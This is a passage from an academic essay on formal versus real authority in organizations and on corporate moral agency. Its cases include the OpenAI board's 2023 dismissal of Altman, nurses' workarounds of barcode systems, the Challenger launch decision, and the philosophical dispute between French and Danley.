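A more serious limitation here is that an informed superior in the model always gets her way. Aghion and Tirole leave out the possibility that the subordinate quits, because in their basic version the superior's choice never leaves him worse off than having no project. They say quitting matters if her favourite project would badly hurt him. The threat to quit was decisive in the best-known recent dispute over who controls a company.

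### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The board had the right to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On November 17, four directors removed him. They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. Altman was back within a week. Several of the people involved testified about it in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft.

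Some of the testimony suggests that the board had little real authority even before the dismissal. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, report that Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not being very informed. Directors who don't know about a product can't decide whether to release it, even if they have the formal right to. Her testimony fits another result of Aghion and Tirole's, that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's may do better by withholding information from her, but it isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI had that motive.

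The directors may have judged Altman wrongly, but they had considered the matter before dismissing him and were not just approving somebody else's proposal. Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than a single act. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year.

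Altman's removal also took effect. Mira Murati, the head of technology, briefly became chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026), and the board then replaced her with Emmett Shear. Altman, now outside the company, had to text Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

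More than 750 employees soon signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a digest of the trial evidence. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had left with him, so the staff had a possible employer if they resigned. Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal, thought a director should have contacted him, and worried that employees would leave en masse, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. The board agreed to reinstate Altman five days after removing him.

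It is hard to say how much of this was Microsoft's doing. Musk's lawyer confronted Nadella with his remark about OpenAI in an interview, "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, but he had good reason to play down Microsoft's control because Musk was suing the company. The jury also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new members for OpenAI's board, which oversees Altman, but the texts don't show that Nadella chose anyone.

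The staff and the board of OpenAI wanted different people to run the company, and the staff got their choice. By the test applied to the engineer, the staff had more real authority over the outcome than the directors. But the directors gave way because the staff, with Microsoft's help, could make refusing ruinous, whereas the head of purchasing signs because she thinks the engineer probably knows best. A superior who defers to an expert can sincerely adopt his proposal as her own, but directors who reinstate a man they have just dismissed for dishonesty may still think they were right to dismiss him.

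Still, the staff could not reinstate Altman themselves. Without the board, the most they could do was follow him to Microsoft, where he would not have been chief executive of OpenAI. Their letter therefore demanded that the board bring him back and then resign. Altman returned under an agreement with the board, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. One of them, McCauley, resigned after Altman's reinstatement, according to Piedmont Exedra. The fourth, D'Angelo, remained on the new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

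Altman's dismissal had formal authority even though hundreds of employees thought it was wrong. For five days he was not chief executive and other people were, and those employees treated the decision as one that the board had to reverse. Barnard might have said that the dismissal never had any authority, because he held that an order has authority only if the people who receive it accept it.

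## Written rules and the rules people follow

People in organizations often disregard written rules, usually without a dispute like the one at OpenAI. A *rule in force* is one that people in an organization follow, appeal to and criticize one another for breaking, whether or not it is written down.

Practice can depart from the written rules in several ways. Managers may never enforce a rule, or staff may work around it because it gets in the way of the job. A company may keep a rule mainly to show outsiders that it has one. People may also keep following a rule to the letter while their idea of what it requires slowly changes, which seems to have happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

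### Rules that nobody enforces

In the late 1940s the sociologist Alvin Gouldner led a research team at a plant that mined gypsum and turned it into wallboard. *Wildcat strikes at the Gypsum Plant*, a University of Bergamo teaching case based on the study, describes a workplace that ran on long-established routines that managers and workers took for granted.

The plant had a no-smoking rule that its insurers wanted, but managers and workers both ignored it, and people put out their cigarettes only when an inspector was due. Gouldner called this pattern *mock bureaucracy*. His 1954 book on the plant, *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, contrasts it with two others. According to Simon & Schuster's summary of the book, managers enforce the rules and workers obey them in the "representative" pattern, while workers resist managers' attempts to enforce the rules in the "punishment-centered" pattern.

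The Bank Wiring men hid their limit on output from the company, but the smokers did not need to hide their smoking from their managers. If a cigarette had started a fire, the company could have shown its insurers a written ban, but the plant manager could hardly have told the man who dropped the cigarette that the company did not allow smoking.

The written rule still mattered, because it applied on inspection days and a new manager could always start enforcing it again. A stricter manager did take over during this period and began to enforce rules that his predecessor had not. The workers resented this as a breach of their understanding with the company. So the workplace also had an unwritten rule about how strict a manager should be.

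### Workarounds

Nobody at the gypsum plant seems to have cared much about the purpose of the smoking rule, but nurses who skip a safety check usually do care about its purpose, which is to make sure each patient gets the right drug. In hospitals with barcode systems, nurses are supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug label before giving a dose, and the software raises an alert if something doesn't match.

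In a study published in 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues examined how nurses in five hospitals used barcode systems for giving medication. According to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* in Today's Hospitalist, they analyzed nearly 308,000 medication administrations and found that nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. The researchers identified 31 causes of workarounds. For example, some drugs had no barcode or an unreadable one, and sometimes a nurse would have had to wake a patient to scan the wristband.

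Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a nurse who found a smudged label, copied the drug's label from the hospital's ordering system and pasted that in instead. A workaround like this might never be recorded as an override, because the software receives a valid input. The true rate of workarounds could be higher than the override figures, although some overrides may have been proper. The newsletter also reports that a 2021 study still found such problems to be widespread, so they weren't only due to nurses getting used to new equipment.

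The workarounds were risky, and Koppel warned that failing to deal with their causes could kill many people. His group advised hospitals to make their procedures easier to follow than to evade, rather than simply telling nurses to obey.

If an organization depends on workarounds, strict obedience to its rules should slow it down, and workers sometimes use this as a weapon. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes "working to rule", in which workers do exactly what the rules agreed between managers and union leaders require. According to the essay, those rules are usually so far from the realities of the job that following them strictly slows production drastically.

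The essay gives no measurements. People who work to rule are trying to cause delay and can choose the most obstructive reading of every instruction, so the slowdown may overstate how bad the rules are. Still, the tactic could hardly work if people normally did everything the rules required. It is also awkward for managers to complain about staff who are following the rules.

### Rules kept for outsiders

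The gypsum plant's smoking rule existed partly to satisfy an insurer. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that much official structure has a similar origin. Organizations adopt certain departments and procedures, whether or not these improve the work, because lawmakers, professions and the public expect a proper organization to have them. Having them makes an organization look legitimate and helps it attract money and support.

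Following the procedures outsiders expect may be expensive, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations respond by *decoupling*, which means keeping official rules for outside approval while daily work follows other rules. The arrangement survives because insiders avoid inspecting one another too closely and assume that everyone acts in good faith. Schools, for instance, may check teachers' certificates carefully but rarely watch them teach.

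Their article presented a theory with examples, and other researchers later tested the theory. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (James Westphal and Edward Zajac, 2001) studied large American companies that had announced share buybacks. Many did not carry them out, especially where the chief executive had more power over the board. A buyback announcement usually permits purchases without promising them, so a company that buys nothing hasn't necessarily broken a rule. But if the companies had merely changed their minds, the link with the chief executive's power would be hard to explain.

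Decoupling can also end. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett described an elementary school where teachers had long had considerable freedom from official accountability standards. When a new principal started enforcing those standards in the classroom, turmoil followed. Decoupled rules can therefore still cause trouble, because someone with formal authority may later decide to enforce them.

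### The night before the Challenger launch

The people in these examples knew, or could easily have found out, that their practice differed from the written rule. At NASA it was harder to tell. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The rubber-like O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters had failed, and hot gas had escaped through the joint. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

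NASA had an elaborate official process for deciding whether to launch a shuttle. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at Marshall and other centers reviewed the certificates, then the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally the head of space flight, Jesse Moore. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, called the decision to launch flawed but found that NASA had followed this review process "in a procedural sense".

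On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit. They feared that cold, stiff O-rings would take too long to seal the joint. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues to make sure this would be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

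At 8:45 that evening they presented their case to NASA by teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, the engineers had seen their worst case of gas blowing past a primary seal.

The NASA officials were not persuaded. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, and when they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that it might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled (by Thiokol's reading of the data, he later told the Presidential Commission), but that he would not recommend launching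 against the contractor's advice.

Hardy was appealing to a rule, and nobody on the call challenged it. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who officially made recommendations to Mulloy, had just said he could not recommend a launch, which would have stopped it.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, which turned into about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager agreed to recommend launching. Kilminster read out their reasons on the teleconference. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster then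 signed the recommendation and faxed it to NASA.

The people with formal authority on the chart seem to have made this decision, rather than an informal group. The engineers, who had less formal authority, prevailed until the managers used theirs. Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's flight readiness documents, so his signature was the normal way for the company to commit itself. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly calls the managers' private discussion an unethical forum for making the decision. Yet he testified that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves.

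He also complained that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night had to prove that they weren't. Lund remembered it the same way. He told the Presidential Commission that they had tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, had failed, and had not noticed at the time that "the roles kind of switched". If they were right, people took care to get the right signature that night but departed from a rule about the burden of proof.

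Something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Its managers told NASA that they could not assure that it was safe to fly, because they didn't know what the ice on the launch pad would do. A NASA engineering director did not take this as a "no-go", because Rockwell's objections usually sounded different. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Presidential Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. But the episode suggests that in practice NASA recognized a contractor's "no" only when it was worded in a familiar way.

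Neither Aldrich nor Moore heard about the argument with Thiokol before the launch. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy warned Aldrich that bad weather could delay the recovery of the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings. He later explained that his own level was responsible for the problem and had resolved it, and that no launch criterion was involved. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. He didn't tell Aldrich either, because "that is not the reporting channel", so following the organization chart helped keep the news from the people at the top.

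### How damage became acceptable

Many people concluded that NASA's managers had broken safety rules to keep to their schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan started with the same idea. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct and picked the three most controversial violations for close study. She found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. She told a journalist that they were "completely consistent with NASA rules" and that the Presidential Commission had made a mistake (Davies, 1996, *Risk in the rules*).

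The waivers are Vaughan's best example. In 1985, after a flight with serious O-ring damage, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Members of the Presidential Commission were angry because they thought waiving the constraint meant ignoring it. Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after the review. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters. Vaughan also found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle. Before the first shuttle flight, NASA had adopted a procedure for judging the risks that remained after engineers had done all they could.

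NASA had gradually come to accept far more damage than it had at the start. When engineers found unexpected erosion on an O-ring, they first treated it as a possible danger. They analyzed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and set a numerical limit. If the next flight came back safely, the decision became a precedent for the one after. Each step seemed reasonable to the people taking it, and Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the risk assessments and had agreed with them.

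The signs of danger were also confusing. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with little or no damage might follow one with a damaged O-ring, so people thought they had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, people found its regularity reassuring. Reviews at the higher levels didn't help much, because a day of argument at the lowest level had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top. And because people had followed all the rules, they believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

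Some of the rules depended on people's judgments of what counted as an anomaly or a critical problem, and as those judgments changed, people could follow the rules for years while reporting less and less. Projects had to log flight anomalies and report them to Aldrich's level, but Aldrich told the Presidential Commission that the booster project no longer considered O-ring erosion an anomaly, so it didn't log it. Critical problems also had to go up to him, and he concluded that the people at Marshall hadn't thought this one significant enough.

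Vaughan had much more time than the commission, which had to finish in three months. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. She also points out that of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify. Her account of the waivers in particular seems hard to dispute.

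Aldrich testified that in the summer of 1985, NASA headquarters and Marshall held reviews of the O-ring problem without going through his office, against the documented reporting channels. Even when people follow procedure, that doesn't show why they acted as they did. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, which they could have done with all the required signatures.

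When Vaughan sent her draft to the participants, only Boisjoly objected. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point. Her theory explains very well how sensible people kept flying with damaged seals for years, but it seems a less complete explanation of the half hour in Utah, when the managers already had a recommendation against launching and two engineers were pleading with them to keep it.

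The pattern recurred, however, with the shuttle Columbia. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit its wing at launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier missions, and NASA had repeatedly judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, quotes the program manager as saying a few days after the accident, "We were comfortable with it."

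### Which rules are in force

One way to tell whether a rule is in force is to see whom people criticize. At the gypsum plant, people would have criticized a foreman for reporting a smoker sooner than they would have criticized the smoker. On ordinary days the smoking ban was not in force, and the plant in effect had a rule that permitted smoking.

In the hospitals, by contrast, the rule in force is more or less the written one, with unwritten exceptions for smudged labels and sleeping patients. Nurses scanned most doses without overriding an alert, and a nurse who skipped a readable barcode out of laziness could probably expect a rebuke. It would be a mistake to infer from the workarounds that the hospitals had no rule about scanning, or to take the manual literally.

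When an organization has decoupled its rules from its work, an official rule may be in force for some staff and not for others. Those who prepare reports for regulators or investors may follow it scrupulously and correct one another's mistakes, while other employees may never have read it. Peter French warned against confusing a company's basic policy with its public image, but a decoupled policy is properly adopted and filed like any other, so an observer has to watch how people work to tell it apart from a policy that guides them.

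Drift is the hardest to detect because a rule's meaning changes while its wording stays the same, and people still sincerely appeal to that wording. In January 1986, a philosopher with NASA's chart and manuals would have identified the right officials and signatures, and an accurate map of who influenced whom would not have changed the philosopher's understanding much. To learn what "acceptable risk" had come to mean, the philosopher would have had to read the earlier decisions in order, as Vaughan did. Those decisions had never set a minimum temperature for the joint, so when Thiokol's engineers asked for one, Mulloy could correctly object that they were proposing a new rule.

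## The objection set out premise by premise

In 1980 the philosopher John Danley used the gap between official rules and practice to argue against Peter French's theory. His paper, "Corporate Moral Agency: The Case for Anthropological Bigotry", replied to French's article of the year before. *Corporate Moral Agency*, a set of lecture notes on Danley's paper, summarizes the argument as follows. A decision structure doesn't reflect how people in companies actually make decisions, and if it did, it would no longer be a standard for telling which actions are the company's.

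With the missing steps filled in, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision structure gives a company intentions only if it describes how decisions there come about and also separates the company's decisions from everything else that people there do.
2. The official structure often fails to describe how decisions come about.
3. A structure redrawn to match whatever happens doesn't separate the company's decisions from anything, because it excludes nothing.
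4. The decision structure must be either the official one or one redrawn to match whatever happens.
5. So wherever the official structure fails to describe how decisions come about, no decision structure gives the company intentions.

Danley went further than this conclusion. He held that only persons, who have particular physical and mental properties, can be morally responsible, and that companies can't intend anything. He also accused French of changing the meaning of "intend", since in the new sense plants, animals and chess computers might have intentions too. He preferred to think of a company as a machine "controlled by the few for the benefit of the few", and wanted people to focus their concern on its designers and operators.

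### A routine purchase and a bribe

A useful test is the manufacturer whose head of purchasing signs whatever an engineer recommends. Suppose its manual says that engineers may recommend suppliers, and that the head of purchasing compares at least three offers and approves one. The manual also states a policy of buying parts that meet the company's specifications at a competitive price. In practice she doesn't compare offers. In March the engineer recommends valves from a supplier whose products have lasted well, and she signs. In June the engineer takes $10,000 from another firm's salesman and recommends that firm's valves, and she signs again. The June valves also meet the specifications and cost about the same.

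Most people would want to describe these purchases differently. In March the company chose a supplier, through somebody who knew about valves. In June one of its employees sold its business for his own gain. But none of the structures in Danley's argument distinguishes between them:

| Structure applied | March (honest recommendation) | June (bribed recommendation) |
|---|---|---|
| The manual, if her signature is enough | The company decided | The company decided |
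| The manual, if she must also compare the offers | The company didn't decide | The company didn't decide |
| A redrawn structure: "The company buys from whoever the engineer names" | The company decided | The company decided |

On the stricter reading of the manual, the company may not have chosen a supplier for years. French's policy test doesn't help either, because the June valves comply with the policy. If they had cost twice as much, the test would have excluded the purchase, but it would also have excluded a purchase at the same price that the engineer had recommended by honest mistake.

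French had himself considered a case of bribery. His main example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel. Goto's *Corporate Moral Agency*, a survey in Japanese of the dispute between French and Manuel Velasquez, reports that French allowed that an executive might vote to join because of a bribe. The executive's act and the company's act would then have different "causal ancestors", meaning different reasons. The executive wanted the money, while the company joined because this fitted a general policy such as increasing profits.

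By the same reasoning, the manufacturer decided to buy the June valves for the reasons in its purchasing policy. If a seller bribes a surveyor and a buyer relies on the surveyor's advice, she still buys the house intentionally, and her reason is that she thinks it is sound. Perhaps the company also bought intentionally, on bad advice. If so, we can correctly count both purchases as the company's, as long as the bribe is not one of the company's reasons.

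But the house buyer has at least formed a belief about the house. At Gulf, other executives could have weighed the profits from the cartel even if one of them had been thinking only of his bribe. At the manufacturer, only the engineer thought about the June valves, and he was thinking about $10,000. If his reasons for choosing them are the company's reasons, the company bought the valves in order to enrich him, which can't be right. If they aren't, it is hard to find anyone who applied the company's policy to the purchase. The policy may still have had some effect, because he might not have dared to recommend valves that failed the specifications. But French needs much more than that, because he says the company's desire and belief caused the act.

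### Whether a structure has to describe anything

French could try to avoid the dilemma by rejecting the first premise. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal without describing how players choose them. A decision structure might likewise determine which acts are the company's without describing office life, which would be a task for sociologists.

According to Goto, Velasquez grants that background rules can make an employee's act count as the company's, but denies that this makes the company's act intentional. In a 2003 paper, Velasquez compared companies to toy soldiers. Children can announce that one toy soldier believes another is his enemy, and then play accordingly, whatever the soldiers are like. Velasquez thinks people assign beliefs and intentions to companies in the same way.

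If French gave up the requirement that an organization chart describe how decisions are actually made, whoever wrote the manufacturer's manual could settle, before anybody had heard of the bribe, what the company would intend in June. People might find it useful to talk as if the company had that intention, but the intention would not explain why the valves arrived.

In the mid-1990s French replaced his account of intention as desire plus belief with one based on planning, which he took from the philosopher Michael Bratman. On this account, a company intends things by making plans and committing to them. This suits purchasing fairly well, since a company that signs a three-year contract for valves may arrange its maintenance and budget around them. But Goto reports that French still relied on the decision structure to explain why employees' coordinated acts count as carrying out a company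 plan. If practice departs from the official structure, French still has to say which of the two he means.

### A chart that binds nobody

An accurate chart may not be enough either. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, imagines drawing up an organization chart for a group of three people who don't know one another, Boris Johnson, the reader and himself. He writes policies that give him discretion to commit a crime, then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. His act conforms to the chart and the policies, but it would be absurd to say that the group did it. He calls the chart a sham and concludes that a decision structure matters only if it has normative authority, roughly, that it really binds the people it names.

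Strudler's chart could be entirely accurate. He gave himself discretion and used it, and he could have written that Johnson's only duty was to carry on as usual. More accurate charts would therefore not solve this problem, which is different from Danley's. The manufacturer's manual is the reverse case. It misdescribes who chooses the suppliers, but it isn't a sham if the accounts department refuses to pay for an order without the right signature and the head of purchasing took the job knowing she would have to answer for what she signed.

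French might reply that his theory applies to a company's employees, and Johnson is not one. Strudler tests this reply with the example of Gustav, who trims trees as a Volkswagen employee. The company dismisses him, he sets up his own firm, and Volkswagen hires the firm to trim the same trees under the same direction. If employment makes the difference, Volkswagen itself trimmed the trees when Gustav was an employee but no longer does, which Strudler finds arbitrary. He also doubts that anything binds most employees of a large company into a single agent.

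The tree-trimming example only slightly weakens French's theory, because the theory is mainly about decisions, and Volkswagen intended to have its trees trimmed all along, whoever did the work. The problem is greater if the person who leaves is the one who decides. Suppose the manufacturer makes the engineer redundant and hires him back as a consultant, and the head of purchasing goes on signing whatever the engineer recommends. The company picks its valves as it did before, so the engineer's being an employee can't be what made his choices count.

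### Decisions from bargaining and routine

In *Seeing the elephant*, Metzger and Dalton ask whether a decision is still "corporate" when the real power lies outside the organization chart. They also argue that French makes companies look too much like a *rational actor*, a single decision-maker who chooses suitable means to its goals. They contrast this picture with two other models.

In the *bureaucratic politics* model, an organization consists of groups with different interests, and its decisions result from bargaining among them. The people involved change with the issue, and their influence depends on things like expertise and personality as well as on their posts. At the manufacturer, the engineer might want the most durable valves, the production manager the fastest delivery and the finance department the lowest price. They agree to split the order between two suppliers, which none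 of them wanted. The storeroom staff then find it a nuisance to stock two kinds of valve and reorder only one. People who lost an argument, or had no part in it, can still change the result when they carry out the decision.

The *organizational process* model treats a large company as a loose alliance of units, each of which handles its problems through standard operating procedures. When a problem comes up, a unit searches its existing procedures until it finds one that seems to fit. It has a limited number of procedures, all designed for recurring problems, so a new problem may get an unsuitable response. The procedures also change slowly. If the manufacturer's stock system automatically reorders from the last supplier, the company might keep buying that supplier's valves for years after they have become a poor choice, without anyone deciding to.

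Only the bargaining directly challenges the chart as a guide to who decides. A written procedure may describe the automatic reordering perfectly, and French could reply that his theory is about exactly such procedures and policies. The reordering is still a difficulty for him because nobody considers the purchase. Metzger and Dalton ask who, on his theory, is morally responsible for outcomes that nobody in the hierarchy intended and that harm the company itself. They mention Sears, where new incentive pay at the car-repair centers encouraged employees to overcharge customers fraudulently, although no one had suggested that the top managers who adopted the scheme intended fraud.

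This is a problem for Danley as well. According to the notes on his paper, he objected that French's view makes "crimes without criminals" possible. Metzger and Dalton think companies can do wrong without any identifiable person being responsible. If they are right, we will sometimes look for the operators of the machine and find nobody to blame.

Despite their criticisms of French, Metzger and Dalton conclude that companies can be moral agents. Following the British philosopher G. J. Warnock, they require an agent to have some ability to consider alternatives, appreciate the reasons for and against them, choose, and act on the choice. Bargaining and routine can impair all of these abilities. But human beings also settle for the first acceptable option, deceive themselves and have conflicting wishes. Metzger and Dalton argue that if people still qualify as moral agents, companies can too.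 They expect most corporate wrongdoing, however, to be negligent or reckless rather than intentional.

The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks companies are too muddled to be agents, but it helps less with power outside the organization chart. When one person wavers between two suppliers, the wavering is clearly that person's, but when three managers disagree, we still have to settle which of their reasons, if any, were the company's. Metzger and Dalton come closest to settling this when they say that orders from senior managers may be "parochial rather than organizational in intent" unless they are consistent with policies or mandates from the board. This is very close to French's own policy test, so it again relies on official materials.

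### How often the official structure fails

The studies of Hawthorne, Milo and Microsoft don't measure what share of a company's decisions people make without formal authority. Formal authority also mattered more in some cases than in others. At Milo, the assistant manager seems to have had much more influence than his superior. At Thiokol, on the night before the Challenger launch, managers used their formal authority to overrule their engineers.

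Some gaps between rules and practice, such as the Bank Wiring men's limit on output and the nurses' workarounds, don't matter to Danley's argument, because they mostly affected how people carried out decisions. An official structure can also leave things out without being wrong. If the manual said only that the head of purchasing approves suppliers, she would be complying with it when she signed an order unread. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that signing without reading can even be sensible.

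Metzger and Dalton give some idea of where to expect gaps, based on earlier literature rather than their own measurements. They think decisions are most likely to resemble those of a rational actor in small organizations, highly centralized ones, and large firms that face strong competition. They also think that complexity encourages bargaining, and that large, old organizations rely more on standard procedures, especially for recurring decisions. So a company's chart might accurately show how it decides to close a plant but be useless for understanding how it buys valves.

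How far practice must diverge from the organization chart for Danley's objection to work depends on what he is trying to prove. French says that a company's decision structure makes statements about its intentions true. If French means the official structure, one clear counterexample is enough to refute him, and the engineer who places the orders himself for five years without objection seems to be one. To show that companies in general have no intentions, Danley would need such cases to be nearly universal, and the evidence doesn't come close to showing that.

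### A company that can't break the law

Danley also argued that the official structure gives wrong answers about which acts are the company's. According to the notes, he said that if a company's actions were defined by its decision structure, including its charter (the document that establishes the company and states what it may do), a company could never act illegally. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures granted charters one at a time and commonly limited each company's purpose, but modern charters often permit any lawful business, so crime may be almost the only thing they exclude. If an act outside the charter isn't the company's, every crime is an act of the employees alone.

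French could hardly accept this, since he wanted to hold Gulf answerable for joining a cartel. He can say that a company's charter doesn't have to permit everything the company does. On his account, joining the cartel was Gulf's act because its executives followed the proper procedure and the decision fitted a policy of increasing profits.

But suppose Gulf also had a written policy of obeying competition law. Joining an illegal cartel would fit its policy of increasing profits but violate this one. If a decision has to satisfy every policy, a company with a policy of obeying the law is again incapable of crime. If satisfying one policy is enough, the policy of increasing profits will cover a great deal, including much of what employees do on their own initiative to meet a sales target. French has to say which policies count. He could naturally answer that the ones people in the company act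 on count, but he would have to look at the working structure to find those out.

### What a description of practice can exclude

Danley is right about a structure that somebody redraws after every event. If the manufacturer's working structure were only a record of who had done what, the June purchase would become another entry in it, and no purchase could fall outside it.

A description of practice is usually more general than that. Someone who studied five years of purchases might conclude that the engineer chooses valves for their durability and price, which would make the June purchase an exception. But frequency is a poor standard. If the engineer had taken bribes throughout the five years, an honest choice would be the exception. If he fell ill and a colleague chose sensibly in his place, that would also be an exception, but the company would still have chosen a supplier.

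A better description includes what people treat as a mistake. French compared the organization chart to a grammar, and real grammars suggest an answer to Danley. Linguists work out the grammar of a language from the way its speakers talk. The grammar they produce still counts many sentences as errors, including some that people often say, partly because speakers correct themselves and one another. At the manufacturer, the engineer hid the payment, the head of purchasing would not have signed if she had known about it, and the accounts department would have stopped the order. These facts are as much a part of how the company buys valves as the fact that the engineer chooses them. A description that included them could count the March purchase as an ordinary company decision and the June one as a fraud on the company.

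So describing practice leaves at least one standard in place. Danley's third premise is true of a bare record of events, but his fourth is false, because a description that includes people's own corrections is neither the official structure nor one redrawn to match whatever happens.

Danley could still object that the standards in such a description might be bad. In a purchasing department where everyone takes money from suppliers and resents the one colleague who refuses, an accurate description would treat bribed choices as normal. This probably doesn't count against the description. People do say that corruption was how such a company did business, and they would probably blame it more than they would blame the manufacturer for one engineer's $10,000.

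## The reply that the structure in force is the one members accept

The engineer hid his $10,000 because he knew what his colleagues would think of it. Nobody had written down that he chose the suppliers, but his colleagues had firm views about how he should choose them. A defender of Peter French could therefore argue that a company's decision structure consists of the rules its people accept, whether or not anyone has written them down.

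Whether people accept a rule is a fact that an observer can discover, but the rule is still a standard, because people can break it. Suppose a family agrees not to use phones at dinner. The children and their father sometimes sneak a look, and whoever notices complains. The family has the rule even though somebody breaks it every week. They would not have it if they had just written it down and forgotten about it.

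### Testing for a rule in force

The three marks of a rule in force, which are regular conduct, criticism and appeal, can serve as a test of acceptance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used roughly this test to distinguish a society's rules from its habits. At the manufacturer, the results might look like this:

| Possible rule | Do people regularly act on it? | Do they criticize departures? | Do they cite it as a reason? |
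|---|---|---|---|
| The head of purchasing compares three offers | No | No | No |
| The engineer chooses valves for durability and price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody takes money from suppliers | Almost always | Yes | Yes |
| The purchasing staff have coffee at ten | Yes | No | No |

In March the engineer chose the valves that he thought would last, as the accepted rule required, so the company chose them. In June he broke two accepted rules, so his choice doesn't count as the company's. If he had honestly misjudged the valves and paid twice what they were worth, his colleagues would have criticized his judgment without denying that the choice was his to make. Most people would want to say that the company had then made a bad purchase, and on this view it would have. Under French's own policy test, the purchase would not have counted as the company's.

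The June order is more complicated, because until somebody discovers the bribe, the accounts department pays the invoice and the storeroom clears a shelf, just as in March. The June order differs from the March one only in what people would do if they knew. They might cancel the order, or dismiss the engineer and keep the valves, which are good. But keeping the valves would be a new decision, made by the company when the bribe came to light.

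Acceptance also helps with two problems that French's theory had with charts and employment. Strudler's chart for himself, Boris Johnson and the reader did not bind Johnson or the reader, because they had never accepted any part of it. If the manufacturer makes the engineer redundant and hires him back as a consultant, he still chooses the company's valves, because everyone there continues to treat his choice as final.

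The accepted rule also affects what people do, as French's theory requires. People at the manufacturer go to the engineer partly because they think he is the right person to ask, whereas the instruction to compare three offers influences no one.

### Hess on tacit structure

The philosopher Kendy Hess holds that tacit elements, including the real power structure, help unify a corporate agent. On her view, the engineer's unofficial position helps make the manufacturer a single agent.

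Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, use Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals, to explain how such an agent might work. Acme has commitments about facts, such as that new products raise profits, and about goals, such as making money and protecting the environment. These commitments function as beliefs and desires because they respond to new information and guide what Acme does. Its members can reason from them without sharing them. For example, directors who care deeply about a river may still vote to put profit first because Acme's existing priorities favor profit. None of this requires Acme to be conscious, and in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) Hess argues that firms can have moral obligations without consciousness.

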